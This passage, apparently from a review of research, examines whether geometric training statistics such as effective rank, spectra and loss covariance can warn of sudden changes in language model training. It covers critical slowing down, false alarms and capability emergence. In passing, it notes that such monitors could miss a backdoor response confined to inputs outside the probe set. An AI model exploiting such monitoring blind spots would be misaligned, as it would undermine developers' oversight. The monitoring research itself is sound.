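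They mainly measure the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last-layer representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This is a property of the model's weights, not its representations. They compute the rank from the matrix's singular values and express it as a percentage of the maximum possible.

Models with nearly the same loss had very different effective ranks. The range was 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5.

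Much of this variation came from two settings. As batch size increased, the rank consistently rose, while the loss improved up to a point and then got worse. Kulkarni and colleagues think that in a small batch, frequent tokens dominate the updates and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions, and that rare tokens appear too seldom to counteract this.

The other setting was weight decay, which continually pulls weights towards zero. Stronger weight decay gave a higher rank at every model size, but the smallest models reached their lowest loss with weak weight decay. A low rank therefore sometimes reflected a well-chosen setting.

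Batch size had only a marginal effect on the rank of the larger models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more dimensions to lose. Halving the rank removes 32 dimensions from a matrix of width 64, but 384 from one of width 768. If that trend continues, these two settings might cause fewer problems in commercial models, but experiments on models with at most 75 million parameters can't establish this.

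Runs that trained on more text also had a higher rank and a lower loss. This result is harder to interpret because those runs also used larger batches, which raise the rank on their own.

Across all 108 models, a higher rank went with a lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). But after controlling for the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. Among the 75-million-parameter models it remained at −0.48, so there may be a real relationship in larger models, although this is based on only 18 of them.

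Kulkarni and colleagues also measured last-layer representations, which are closer to what a geometry alarm would use. The effective rank of these representations varied much less than that of the unembedding matrix and hardly changed with batch size. It rose under strong weight decay and followed no consistent pattern with the learning rate or the amount of text. The rank correlation between effective rank and loss was 0.77, meaning that higher effective rank went with worse performance, but the correlation fell to −0.12 after controlling for the settings. Adding effective rank to a prediction based on model size, compute and token count explained less than 1% more of the variation in loss.

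This is strong evidence against using effective rank to judge whether one model is better than another. It is weaker evidence against using it as an alarm, because Kulkarni and colleagues mostly compared finished models. A sudden jump within a single run could be informative even if the final level is not.

Kulkarni and colleagues wrongly summarise Li and colleagues as linking memorisation to a low effective rank. Li and colleagues found that memorisation grew as the rank rose.

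### Late degradation in small models

Pythia models with 160 million parameters or fewer get worse near the end of pretraining, a problem known as saturation. Earlier researchers attributed it to the low rank of the unembedding matrix. If they were right, a falling rank would be a useful warning that a model was about to get worse.

Near the end of training, Pythia-14M's loss rose and its effective rank dropped abruptly. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration. The only difference in architecture was that the OLMo model ran the attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer one after the other, while Pythia-14M ran them in parallel. The OLMo model showed neither change.

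They then trained the OLMo model on only 8 billion tokens, with a batch size of 32. The effective rank fell substantially, but the loss did not get worse, so a low rank is not enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues also say it isn't necessary, but these three runs don't show that, because none of them got worse without a fall in rank.

How fast the rank falls may matter more than how far. The rank dropped suddenly in Pythia-14M, where the loss got worse, and gradually in the OLMo run, where the loss did not. This is encouraging for alarms that look for sudden changes, but it compares only two runs, and the OLMo run was short.

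A collapsed matrix can also cause damage that doesn't show up in the training loss. Some of the 4-million-parameter models with weak weight decay performed well despite a very low rank. When Kulkarni and colleagues stored these models' weights at lower numerical precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, performance fell severely.

### Equal loss, different spectra

Liu and colleagues trained larger models, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters. They trained each design at several batch sizes until it reached a target loss, then compared the spectra of its activations. Runs with the same loss had systematically different spectra. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences, because three runs that differed only in their random starting point had nearly identical spectra. However, the team checked this for only one design and batch size.

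This need not contradict the finding of Kulkarni and colleagues that batch size barely affects last-layer representations, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues compared whole spectra, computed from every token position, at equal loss, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues compared the effective rank of last tokens at the end of training. Spectra with different shapes can have similar effective ranks.

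The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, probably contributed as well. Most of the runs in *Spectral Lens* used Muon, and the differences between batch sizes were smaller when Liu and colleagues switched to Adam. Kulkarni and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Liu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, which makes the comparison fairer in practice but means that batch size was not the only thing that changed.

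They also found that the spectrum early in training could predict how efficiently a run would learn. They fitted the decay exponent to the tail of the spectrum, leaving out the largest directions. For the 12-layer models, they used the directions ranked 100 to 200. Runs with a smaller exponent early in training, meaning a flatter tail, tended to need fewer tokens to reach the target loss. The rank correlation within each 12-layer design averaged 0.97.

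The correlation was 0.95 for the 36- and 48-layer models, but each of those designs had at most four batch sizes, and four runs will fall in perfect order by chance one time in 24. The prediction also depended on which layer Liu and colleagues measured and when in training they measured it. Early and middle layers gave weak or inconsistent results. In three designs the correlation was negative at the start of training, and in three others it peaked about a fifth of the way through and then weakened.

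This predicts which of several runs will learn fastest, so a developer would need the other runs for comparison. It does not predict an event within one run. It is still some of the better evidence that a spectrum can contain information about the future that the current loss does not.

*Spectral Lens* also examines gradients, which indicate how training would change the weights. Liu and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each of 512 validation passages and stacked the gradients into a matrix. The singular values of this matrix show whether the passages would change the weights in a few shared directions or in many different ones. The result depends on which weights they examine, so they mostly used the same attention matrix in the last layer.

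The activation and gradient spectra often changed separately. Giving the input and output embeddings separate weights mainly changed the activation spectrum, while limiting how far back in the text the model could attend mainly changed the gradient spectrum.

A simplified model in the paper shows why the two can disagree even in a healthy run. Suppose the network learns a direction at rate κ. After time t, the energy in the activations and in the gradients is

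activation energy = (1 − e^(−κt))²

gradient energy = κ² e^(−2κt)

If one direction is learned at a rate of 2 and another at a rate of 1, the faster one always has more activation energy. It also starts with four times as much gradient energy, but after t = 0.69 it has less than the slower direction because less of it is left to learn. The gradient spectrum can shift towards new directions simply because the network has finished learning the old ones, so an alarm based on gradients would need its own baseline.

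### Benign causes of large movements

Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing geometry only between models with matching training settings. The causes below can all move the statistics without any reward hacking or backdoor. Developers schedule most of these causes and could reset the alarm's baseline when they occur, but they don't know in advance when the turning points of pretraining will come.

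- The network moves away from its random starting point. When Roger and colleagues trained the Qwen3 architecture from random weights, its average effective rank on time series fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps.
- Pretraining passes from one phase to the next. In the models that Li and colleagues studied, this included a two- to threefold expansion followed by a contraction.
- A new training stage begins. Li and colleagues saw the effective rank rise in fine-tuning and preference training and fall in reinforcement learning, while Roger and colleagues saw it fall when a language model switched to time series.
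- The batch size or weight decay is different. Kulkarni and colleagues found large effects on the unembedding matrix, and Liu and colleagues found that batch size changed activation spectra. Both compared separate runs, so neither result shows how big a jump would follow a change partway through one.
- The learning rate follows a different schedule. When Kulkarni and colleagues let it fall to only 10% of its peak, instead of 1% or zero, the unembedding matrix kept a higher effective rank, while that of the last-layer representations was lower.
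- The training data is different. In *Logic Before Language*, models that trained on formal logic before ordinary text had a much lower RankMe in the middle and later stages of language training. Not every change of data has this effect: Kulkarni and colleagues swapped one general text collection for another, and the unembedding rank of a 28-million-parameter model moved only from 74.4% to 75.0%.
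- The training objective is different. The modified objective in *NITP* kept the last-layer effective rank substantially higher than standard training did, and made it fluctuate more.
- The architecture is different. Making the input and output embeddings share weights raised the unembedding rank of Kulkarni and colleagues' 4-million-parameter model from 48.7% to 56.2%, with a slightly worse loss.

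## Is there a theoretical reason to expect a warning?

The statistics move so much during ordinary training that a developer needs a reason to expect a particular movement before a sudden change. The reason usually given is critical slowing down, an idea from physics that ecologists use to look for early signs of collapse in lakes, forests and fisheries. A system close to losing its stability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer.

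### Slow recovery near a flat minimum

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss looks like a parabola. If x is a parameter's distance from the minimum and k is the curvature, the loss is about ½kx² above its lowest value and its slope is kx. Each training step moves the parameter downhill by the slope times the learning rate η, while the random choice of training examples adds noise:

x_new = (1 − ηk)x + noise

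Each step keeps a fraction a = 1 − ηk of the displacement, where η is the learning rate and k is the curvature. A disturbance therefore shrinks to about 37% of its size after roughly 1/(ηk) steps, so at a fixed learning rate, recovery time is inversely proportional to curvature. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the same relation for ecosystems.

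If the noise has variance s² at every step, the variance v of x settles where

v = a²v + s², so v = s²/(1 − a²)

The correlation between one value of x and the next is a. As the curvature approaches zero, a approaches one and the variance grows without limit. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, the numbers are:

| Curvature | Recovery time (steps) | Correlation between successive steps | Variance | Average variance within a 200-step window |
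|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 50 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 500 | 32 |

A monitor has access only to the measured variance in the last column. Between the bottom two rows, the true variance rises tenfold but the measured variance rises by less than half, because the parameter doesn't move far enough in 200 steps to show its full variance. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes mention guidelines of at least 30 to 50 observations per window. The window also has to cover several recovery times, which lengthen as the transition approaches.

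Changes in training settings can produce the same signals as a real warning. Smaller batches make the noise stronger, which raises the variance even if the curvature stays the same. At a curvature of 1, cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the correlation from 0.99 to 0.999 without any change in the loss landscape. The learning rate also scales the noise, so the variance would fall about tenfold. The disagreement between the two indicators would be a clue, but not a reliable one. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe systems that recover faster before a transition because their valley narrows instead of flattening, so both indicators fall.

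### Jumps between separate minima

Physicists classify transitions by how the free energy (energy minus temperature times entropy) changes. In a second-order transition, its slope changes continuously, but the rate of change of the slope jumps. The free-energy minimum around the system's current state flattens gradually, which produces critical slowing down. In a first-order transition, the slope itself jumps, because a separate state becomes the one with the lower free energy.

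A curve with two valleys shows why a first-order transition can come without warning:

U = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx

At h = 0 the valleys are equally deep, and each has a curvature of 2. When h rises above 0, the right-hand valley becomes the deeper one and therefore the favoured state. Neither valley has flattened at that point, so a large enough disturbance could carry the system over the ridge with no change in its fluctuations beforehand.

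If the disturbances are small, the system stays in the left-hand valley long after the other has become deeper. The curvature there falls to 1.3 at h = 0.2 and to 0.2 at h = 0.38, and the valley disappears near h = 0.385. A system that stays until then slows down before it jumps, so a first-order transition can give a warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also say that abrupt ecosystem collapses, which resemble first-order transitions, can show slowing down. They add that very fast changes in conditions, or a single large shock, can tip a system without it slowing down first, and that slowing down can also precede harmless changes.

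### How well does training fit either picture?

The physics applies most directly to models defined by an energy function. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) tracks the weight matrix of one such model, the restricted Boltzmann machine, through training. The researchers found a series of thermodynamic phase transitions that shaped the main patterns the model learned.

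For ordinary networks, *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that competition between prediction error and model complexity produces a second-order transition with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in deeper networks. This weakens the case for expecting a warning, since modern language models are deep. But the proof concerns how the best solution changes as the balance between error and complexity shifts, and a training run may be far from the best solution at any moment.

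The theory of critical slowing down also assumes that the system starts in a stable state and that conditions change slowly compared with its recovery, but training guarantees neither. A network that is about to learn something may be near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but can still decrease in some directions, rather than near a minimum.

The simplest deep linear network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. When it is trained to return the input unchanged, its loss is ½(1 − ab)². If both weights start at 0.01, their product starts at 0.0001 and grows roughly exponentially at first, while the loss looks flat. By the time the loss has fallen by 10%, the product is about 0.051, more than 500 times its starting value.

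A developer who watched the weights would have plenty of warning, but not from slow recovery, because the starting point was never stable. The better theoretical case for an alarm during training may therefore be that a network makes internal progress before its performance improves. That case doesn't depend on the order of the transition, but it doesn't identify which statistic would detect the progress.

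### Watching losses move together

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) proposes a statistic based on the loss of each probe example. Hennick and Corlouer reason that a new ability, unlike a memorised answer, changes the loss on many examples at once, so there must be a direction in parameter space that changes all those losses together. The optimiser may start moving along that direction before the ability works, so the losses could begin to fluctuate together while their average is still flat.

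The method takes these steps:

1. At regular intervals, record the loss on every probe example.
2. Keep the most recent records, as a sliding window over training.
3. Compute the covariance between each pair of examples across the window.
4. Find the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Their variance is what Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity, and their participation ratio estimates how many independent patterns of movement there are.

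If the losses of four probe examples fluctuate independently and by the same amount, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1. The heat capacity is then 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the losses start to move almost in unison, the eigenvalues might become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The heat capacity rises to 2.43 and the participation ratio falls to 1.2.

The loss kernel, an earlier method, uses the same kind of covariance. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample many slightly altered copies of a trained model that keep the loss low, and measure how the losses vary across the copies. Hennick and Corlouer mostly use successive steps of the training run instead of sampled copies, so each record requires only one pass through the probe set and the calculation of the covariance. For the first few steps of training, before a window is available, they use a version based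 on small random changes to the weights.

The heat capacity is computed from a matrix of losses, in which each row is a moment in training and each column is a probe example. RankMe instead uses matrices of activations from a single checkpoint, with one row per input and one column per coordinate of the representation. The model's representations could spread into new directions without changing any loss, and the heat capacity would not change either. Success with the heat capacity would therefore only indirectly support an alarm based on effective rank. Critical slowing down also does not predict that effective rank will rise or fall before a transition. It predicts larger and slower fluctuations around a stable state, which a developer could look for in effective rank only by computing it very often.

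Hennick and Corlouer use the order in which their two statistics change to describe the transition. If the heat capacity rises first, they infer that one direction dominates before others become active. If the participation ratio rises first, they infer that several directions are loosening at once. The two are closely related, however. For N probe examples with an average eigenvalue m,

participation ratio = N / (1 + heat capacity/m²)

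If the total variance of the losses stayed constant, each statistic would determine the other, so any difference in their timing must involve a change in the total. The heat capacity is also very sensitive to that total. Doubling every fluctuation multiplies each eigenvalue by 4 and the heat capacity by 16, but leaves the participation ratio unchanged. A noisier stretch of training could therefore look like an approaching transition, as a smaller batch could in the earlier example.

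Steady learning could also cause false signals. Suppose the losses on 100 probe examples have independent noise with a variance of 0.01, and every loss also falls by 0.01 per record over a window of 50 records. The shared decline produces an eigenvalue of about 2.1, while noise alone would rarely produce one above 0.06. The losses move together only because the model is improving gradually. Ecologists often remove the trend before looking for warning signals, and an alarm based on loss covariance would probably need a similar correction. But that correction could also remove the start of the change the developer wants to detect.

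Ordinary learning also reorganises the covariance in subtler ways. Adam and colleagues applied the loss kernel to checkpoints of Inception-v1, an image classifier, and found that broad groups separated before fine ones, as in the clusters that Doimo studied. Each separation could count as a new ability, so a sensitive alarm might fire many times in a healthy run.

### Four known transitions

Hennick and Corlouer tested their method on four kinds of transition. For each, they reproduced a transition they could also measure directly and compared its timing with the spike in heat capacity. They found that the heat capacity gave an early signal in all four cases without tuning.

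- In deep linear networks, the losses began to fluctuate together as the network turned towards a new direction, before it amplified that direction. These networks are simple enough to analyse mathematically, so this is the clearest test of the proposed mechanism.
- Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Their formation produces the sudden gain in copying ability that Howe tracked.
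- Grokking involves a long delay, which leaves plenty of time for a warning.
- Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. It is the closest of the four to the events a safety alarm would need to catch.

The range of settings makes it less likely that the signal is specific to one architecture. But Howe points out that the paper reports no lead time, calibration, false alarm rate or comparison with a simpler baseline. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the average loss on the same probe examples would have worked just as well.

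All four settings were also chosen because they contain a transition. They can provide evidence about sensitivity but almost none about false alarms, since measuring those requires runs without a transition. The evidence about sensitivity is also limited. If each setting counts as one independent trial, four successes out of four are compatible with a true sensitivity below 50%.

Studying only known events can make a warning sign look more reliable than it is. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that variability rose before every known crash in its data, but also that seven other strong rises were not followed by a crash.

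More data of the same kind would not necessarily fix this. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show early warning signals but have no critical transitions. Nobody has shown whether ordinary language model training belongs to such a class. A different spectral statistic that Howe developed looked promising on grokking runs but then failed a confirmation test with new controls, which is some reason for caution.

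### What the probe set leaves out

Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge that their method cannot detect a change that leaves the probe examples unaffected, because the covariance matrix is computed only from the losses on those examples. They argue that the same limit applies to any interpretable method of detecting transitions.

The limit is slightly looser for activation statistics, because a change has to affect the representations of the probe inputs but not the loss. An alarm based on activations might therefore detect some preparation for a new ability that the loss covariance would miss. It would still miss a change confined to other inputs, such as a response to a backdoor trigger that isn't in the probe set.

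Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division with remainders, using different input symbols for each task. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariance between addition and division examples was close to zero, and much smaller than between examples of the same task. In theory, the covariance between tasks is exactly zero if they depend on separate sets of weights. In that case, a probe set of only additions would give no sign that the model was learning to divide.

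A developer can miss a warning by monitoring the wrong part of a system. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, simulated a predator that feeds on the adults of a prey species. As the predator approached collapse, its population size showed no warning sign. The system was slowing down almost entirely along one direction, that of juvenile prey numbers. When the random disturbances affected only adult prey, even juvenile numbers showed no warning sign, because the disturbances barely pushed the system along that direction.

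A training alarm could fail because the probe examples don't respond to the direction that is changing, or because the noise in training doesn't push the model along that direction. Adding more probe examples helps only with the first problem.

A very broad probe set can dilute a narrow change. For example, suppose the losses on 1,000 probe examples each fluctuate independently with a variance of 1. If some of them gain a shared fluctuation, also with a variance of 1, the heat capacity rises from 0 to about 250 when 500 examples are affected, but only to about 0.025 when five are. These values assume a very long window. With only 200 records, independent noise alone would produce a heat capacity of about 5, so the change in five examples would be easy to miss.

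Separate probe sets for different abilities would reduce this dilution, but each additional set would be another opportunity for a false alarm.

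## Do the statistics change before a new capability appears?

Effective rank falls at the very start of training for every task, hard or easy. This fall comes before a small model learns a hard arithmetic task, but on its own it doesn't usefully predict when an ability will appear. Measures tied to one skill do somewhat better, but a developer has to know which skill to look for.

### Billa's eight tasks

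Billa ran the most direct test of whether effective rank changes before a new capability appears, using six transformers of 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model trained on a mixture of eight tasks: copying, reversing and sorting lists of digits, comparing two numbers, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, addition, multiplication, and finding the remainder after division by a prime. Each task had three difficulty levels, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. In 142 of them, the model reached 50% accuracy and stayed there for three checkpoints.

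An earlier version of the paper, *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (2026), covers only the five models up to 85 million parameters. It also uses a lower threshold, 10% accuracy held for five checkpoints.

Within about 200 steps, each task's last-layer RankMe collapsed in every model, then partly recovered. How far it fell depended on the task. The first version gives these floors, along with the step at which the smallest and largest models learned the middle level of each hard task:

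| Task | Collapse floor, average of five models | Step learned, 405,000 parameters | Step learned, 85 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | 2.1 | 8,000 | 2,500 |
| Addition | 3.9 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Multiplication | 5.3 | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| Sorting | 6.2 | 9,000 | 4,000 |

The floor for remainders was close to two at every model size. According to Billa, this is because remainders can sit around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and a circle needs two dimensions. The floors for sorting and multiplication rose with model size, so they reflect the model as well as the task.

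Deeper layers collapsed further than early ones in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked. On the remainder task, the model with 1.8 million parameters had a RankMe of 8.2 in its first layer and 1.7 in its last. Billa describes the collapse as spreading from the top down, which suggests that the last layer began collapsing first, but these measurements show only how far each layer collapsed. The order would be hard to see anyway, because the checkpoints are 100 steps apart and the collapse takes about 200.

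### What moved first

The models learned the hard tasks after the collapse, while RankMe was recovering. In the revised version, effective rank changed before accuracy in all eight hard cases, and gradient rank did so in three. In the first version, the curvature of the loss across the whole model changed before accuracy in only 17% of cases. Billa suggests that a whole-model measure averages away what is happening on any one task, which seems plausible.

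Easy tasks gave no reliable lead. Larger models learned them during the collapse itself, so there was no gap to measure.

The first version reports that, for the model with 25 million parameters, RankMe led on 75% of hard tasks but only 25% of all tasks. Four of the eight tasks are hard, so leading on 75% of them means leading on at least three of all eight, or 37.5%. Unless the two figures use different sets of cases, one of them is wrong.

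That version also used a looser test. Billa correlated the changes in RankMe between checkpoints with the changes in accuracy, shifting one series against the other by up to 20 checkpoints to find the strongest correlation. RankMe counted as a precursor if its changes came first at that shift and the correlation, positive or negative, was stronger than 0.3. Either a rise or a fall in RankMe could therefore count as a warning, but a developer would have to know in advance which one to watch for.

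The revised version adds linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the representations. The probes detected information about the task before the model could use it to answer correctly. This is better evidence of hidden progress than the collapse is, because probes test for task-specific information, while effective rank only measures roughly how many directions the representations use.

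The comparison is still uneven because Billa scored the probes token by token but required the model to get the whole answer right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, gets a four-digit answer right only 41% of the time. So some gap between the probe and behavioural scores would appear even if the model were already using all the information the probe could detect.

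### The collapse comes before everything

The timing makes the eight-out-of-eight result much less impressive. The collapse ends within a few hundred steps, and hard tasks take thousands to learn, so the collapse had to come first. Billa also searches for the RankMe minimum only in the first 10,000 steps. By the first version's dates, models learned 19 of the 120 combinations after step 10,000, so in those cases the minimum would have come before the ability no matter what RankMe did.

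An alarm that went off at step 1,000 of every run would have done just as well, because it would have preceded the new capability in all 56 combinations that took longer than that. Effective rank is useful as an alarm only if it carries information that a fixed alarm doesn't.

Billa tested whether a task's RankMe at the floor predicts which tasks a model will learn sooner. Guessing would put half of all pairs in the right order. In the first version, RankMe ordered 88% of pairs correctly when one task was easy and the other hard, but a person could do that from the task descriptions. Among hard tasks, it ordered 78% of pairs correctly, which Billa attributes largely to sorting and multiplication being at opposite ends of the range. Among easy tasks, it ordered 27% correctly.

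The most informative pairs of tasks are those that models of different sizes learn in opposite orders. The smallest model learned two-digit addition before the middle level of remainders, while the 85-million-parameter model learned them in the opposite order. RankMe predicted the direction of such reversals only 26% of the time. Billa tested 13 geometric measures as event detectors, and none changed before the capability appeared in more than 69% of cases across all model sizes.

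False alarms are a bigger gap in the evidence. Only two of the 144 combinations ended without the ability, so the measured false alarm rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if an alarm had not gone off in either case, the true rate could plausibly be above 70%. The obvious control is to train a model with one task removed from the mixture and still compute RankMe on that task's inputs. If RankMe still collapsed, the collapse could not be a sign that the ability was about to appear.

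Billa concedes much of this. In the first version of the paper, Billa describes the contribution as an anatomy of how abilities form, "not a prediction tool", and warns that a change that comes first is not necessarily a cause. Billa also calls geometry necessary but not sufficient for detailed prediction. "Necessary" is too strong, since nobody prevented the collapse to see whether learning would still happen. Billa proposes an experiment of that kind, which would freeze some layers during the collapse.

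In Billa's defence, a start-up effect unrelated to the tasks would not obviously produce a different floor for each one. The floor may well be related to how many directions a task needs. Billa also has a reason to set easy tasks aside, since no method could measure a lead when the collapse and the learning happen together. But this also means the length of the lead mostly measures how slowly the model learns the task.

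### Logical deduction in Pythia

The revised version reports a long delay in a real language model, Pythia-2.8B. The model learned to answer logical deduction questions, such as inferring that Rex is an animal because Rex is a dog, about 49,000 steps after the geometric change. That is roughly a third of the 143,000 steps in a Pythia training run.

That long lead may not be a warning. In the two smaller Pythia models, RankMe reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256 on all seven of Billa's question sets. If the larger model behaved similarly, the length of the gap depends mostly on when that model learned logical deduction.

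Pythia-410M is close to the missing control. Its effective rank collapsed in nearly the same way on the same kind of question, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell back to 4%. An alarm based on the collapse would have gone off for both models, though only the other one ended up with the ability. These percentages may also come from very few questions. The first version's logical deduction set had 26, and if these results used a set of that size, 28% is about seven correct answers and 4% is one.

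The first version found no consistent lead in the Pythia models. RankMe changed after behaviour did in the 160-million-parameter model, and results were mixed in the 410-million-parameter model. Billa also examined 17 checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B around step 65,000, where the model's arithmetic is known to improve abruptly. RankMe declined steadily on all seven question sets, as expected in the compression phase of pretraining, and showed no distinctive change on arithmetic.

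Billa replies that the questions did not match Pythia's training text, whereas the small models were trained on exactly the kind of input used to measure them. The question sets were also small, with 16 to 200 examples each. Both are fair explanations for a weak signal, but a developer would face the same problems, because general training text is not divided into tasks and the abilities of most concern may have no matching training examples.

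### When does a capability "appear"?

Whether a statistic changes first also depends on how the researcher decides when the ability appeared. Raising the accuracy threshold from 10% to 50% changed Billa's dates for hard tasks by less than 15%. Using the probability of correct answers instead of accuracy made a much larger difference, as the earlier comparison showed.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts only if all five are right. As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady progress on tokens looks like a long flat stretch followed by a leap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. If Z is a continuous score and a benchmark counts only the cases where Z exceeds a threshold τ, then

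reported ability = P(Z > τ)

If individual scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, moving their average from two points below the threshold to two points above it raises the reported pass rate from 2% to 98%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this a general objection in 2023. Researchers had called an ability emergent when small models lacked it and larger ones suddenly had it. The three argued that such abilities "appear due to the researcher's choice of metric" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025, a review of the concept across several sciences), and that a continuous metric would show smooth, predictable improvement. Their claim concerned models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model.

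The objection explains only some cases. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three measures improved once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises a measure of emergence that supports part of the sceptics' case. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would fall short of the measure's cut-off, although the last step is plainly a jump.

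Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that luck could explain emergence, a possibility neither camp had considered much. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 500-million-parameter language model, and reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to different random values. They then trained the copies on a mix of news text and 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies stayed near 0% accuracy because they never learned the answer format, while the others scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The loss, a continuous measure, also split into two groups. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies failed, and when they made up more than 20%, every copy scored at least roughly the guessing rate.

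One training run can gain an ability while another with the same settings does not, and a real difference between them remains when the metric changes. Such runs would make a very good test bed for geometry alarms. The runs that fail to gain the ability are natural negative controls, and a useful statistic would separate them from the successful runs before their scores diverged.

As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of AI models, still treats it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. If the probability of correct answers rises well before accuracy does, a developer with a set of questions and answers can watch that probability for early warning without settling that question. A geometry alarm for a known skill should have to beat this baseline, and Billa's comparison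 does not establish that effective rank does.

### Measuring one concept at a time

A more specific approach is to measure how strongly training acts on the part of the representation that encodes a given concept. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did this in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B for 12 linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places.

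For each checkpoint and layer, they train a linear probe for the concept and take the directions it uses. They then compute the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the representation, which indicates how a small change in each direction would affect the model's predictions. If a fraction π of the squared gradient falls within the concept's k directions, out of d in total, then

engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

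An engagement of zero is what k random directions would give on average. For 16 random directions out of 1,024, the average share is 1.6%, so a share of 6.25% gives an engagement of 2. Concept Energy is this engagement minus that of a control probe trained on randomly assigned labels. The subtraction is meant to leave out whatever a probe could achieve by memorising words.

The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's ability to identify the concept for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and nine in Pythia-1B. The paper acknowledges that this result depends heavily on how the change in Concept Energy is dated. About 45% of the layer-by-layer curves have more than one peak, so choosing the first one favours an early date. Using the highest peak instead lowers the counts to eight and seven. In each model, the point at which half the total Concept Energy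 had accumulated came before the probe's steepest rise for only four concepts and after it for three.

Probes measure what is present in a representation, not what the model can do with it. Wang and colleagues also tested behaviour for one grammatical skill, subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-410M, the probe improved fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, a gap too small for their checkpoints to resolve. The model's own grammar scores rose fastest around step 1,414. In this case the internal signals came well before the behaviour, but Concept Energy, the more elaborate gradient measure, gave no earlier warning than an ordinary probe.

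The study used only 19 checkpoints, at training steps that roughly double each time, and included no runs in which a concept was prevented from forming. Its method also needs labelled examples of every concept, so it can track only skills the developer has already named.

### A shape that becomes useful

Temporal order is weak evidence in any case. Researchers can get further by damaging the geometric structure and seeing what breaks.

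Line-breaking is a convenient task for studying this question. To break lines correctly in fixed-width text, a model must track how many characters are already on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along curved, low-dimensional surfaces called manifolds. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar helix-like curve in Llama-3.1-8B.

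Those studies examined models that could already do the task. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari (2026) followed a small transformer as it learned line-breaking from synthetic text. The model began breaking lines accurately at the same time as a one-dimensional curve formed in its representations, with character counts arranged in order along the curve.

At different points in training, Chaudhari then ablated (removed) the directions that carry the count. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve took shape, ablation raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a line break. The model therefore came to depend on the curve gradually.

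This is stronger evidence than Billa's that geometry and ability are linked, but the geometry changed at the same time as the ability, not before it. Chaudhari also reports signs that the model was escaping from a saddle point, including a temporary direction of negative curvature in the loss. This fits the theoretical doubts about critical slowing down.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied mostly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks, where performance stays flat for a long time and then improves sharply. During the flat stretch, the representations of different tokens became nearly parallel and the models' output tended to be repetitive. They identify slow learning in the attention layers as a key bottleneck. In this setting, an effective rank that stayed low would be a sign that the model was stuck, but it would not by itself show how long the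 model would stay stuck.

### A forecast with proper controls

Howe's experiments on copying are the best available example of how to test a precursor. The same method can be used to test effective rank, but the experiments' success is not evidence that effective rank works as a precursor, because their signal comes from one known component, the previous-token attention head.

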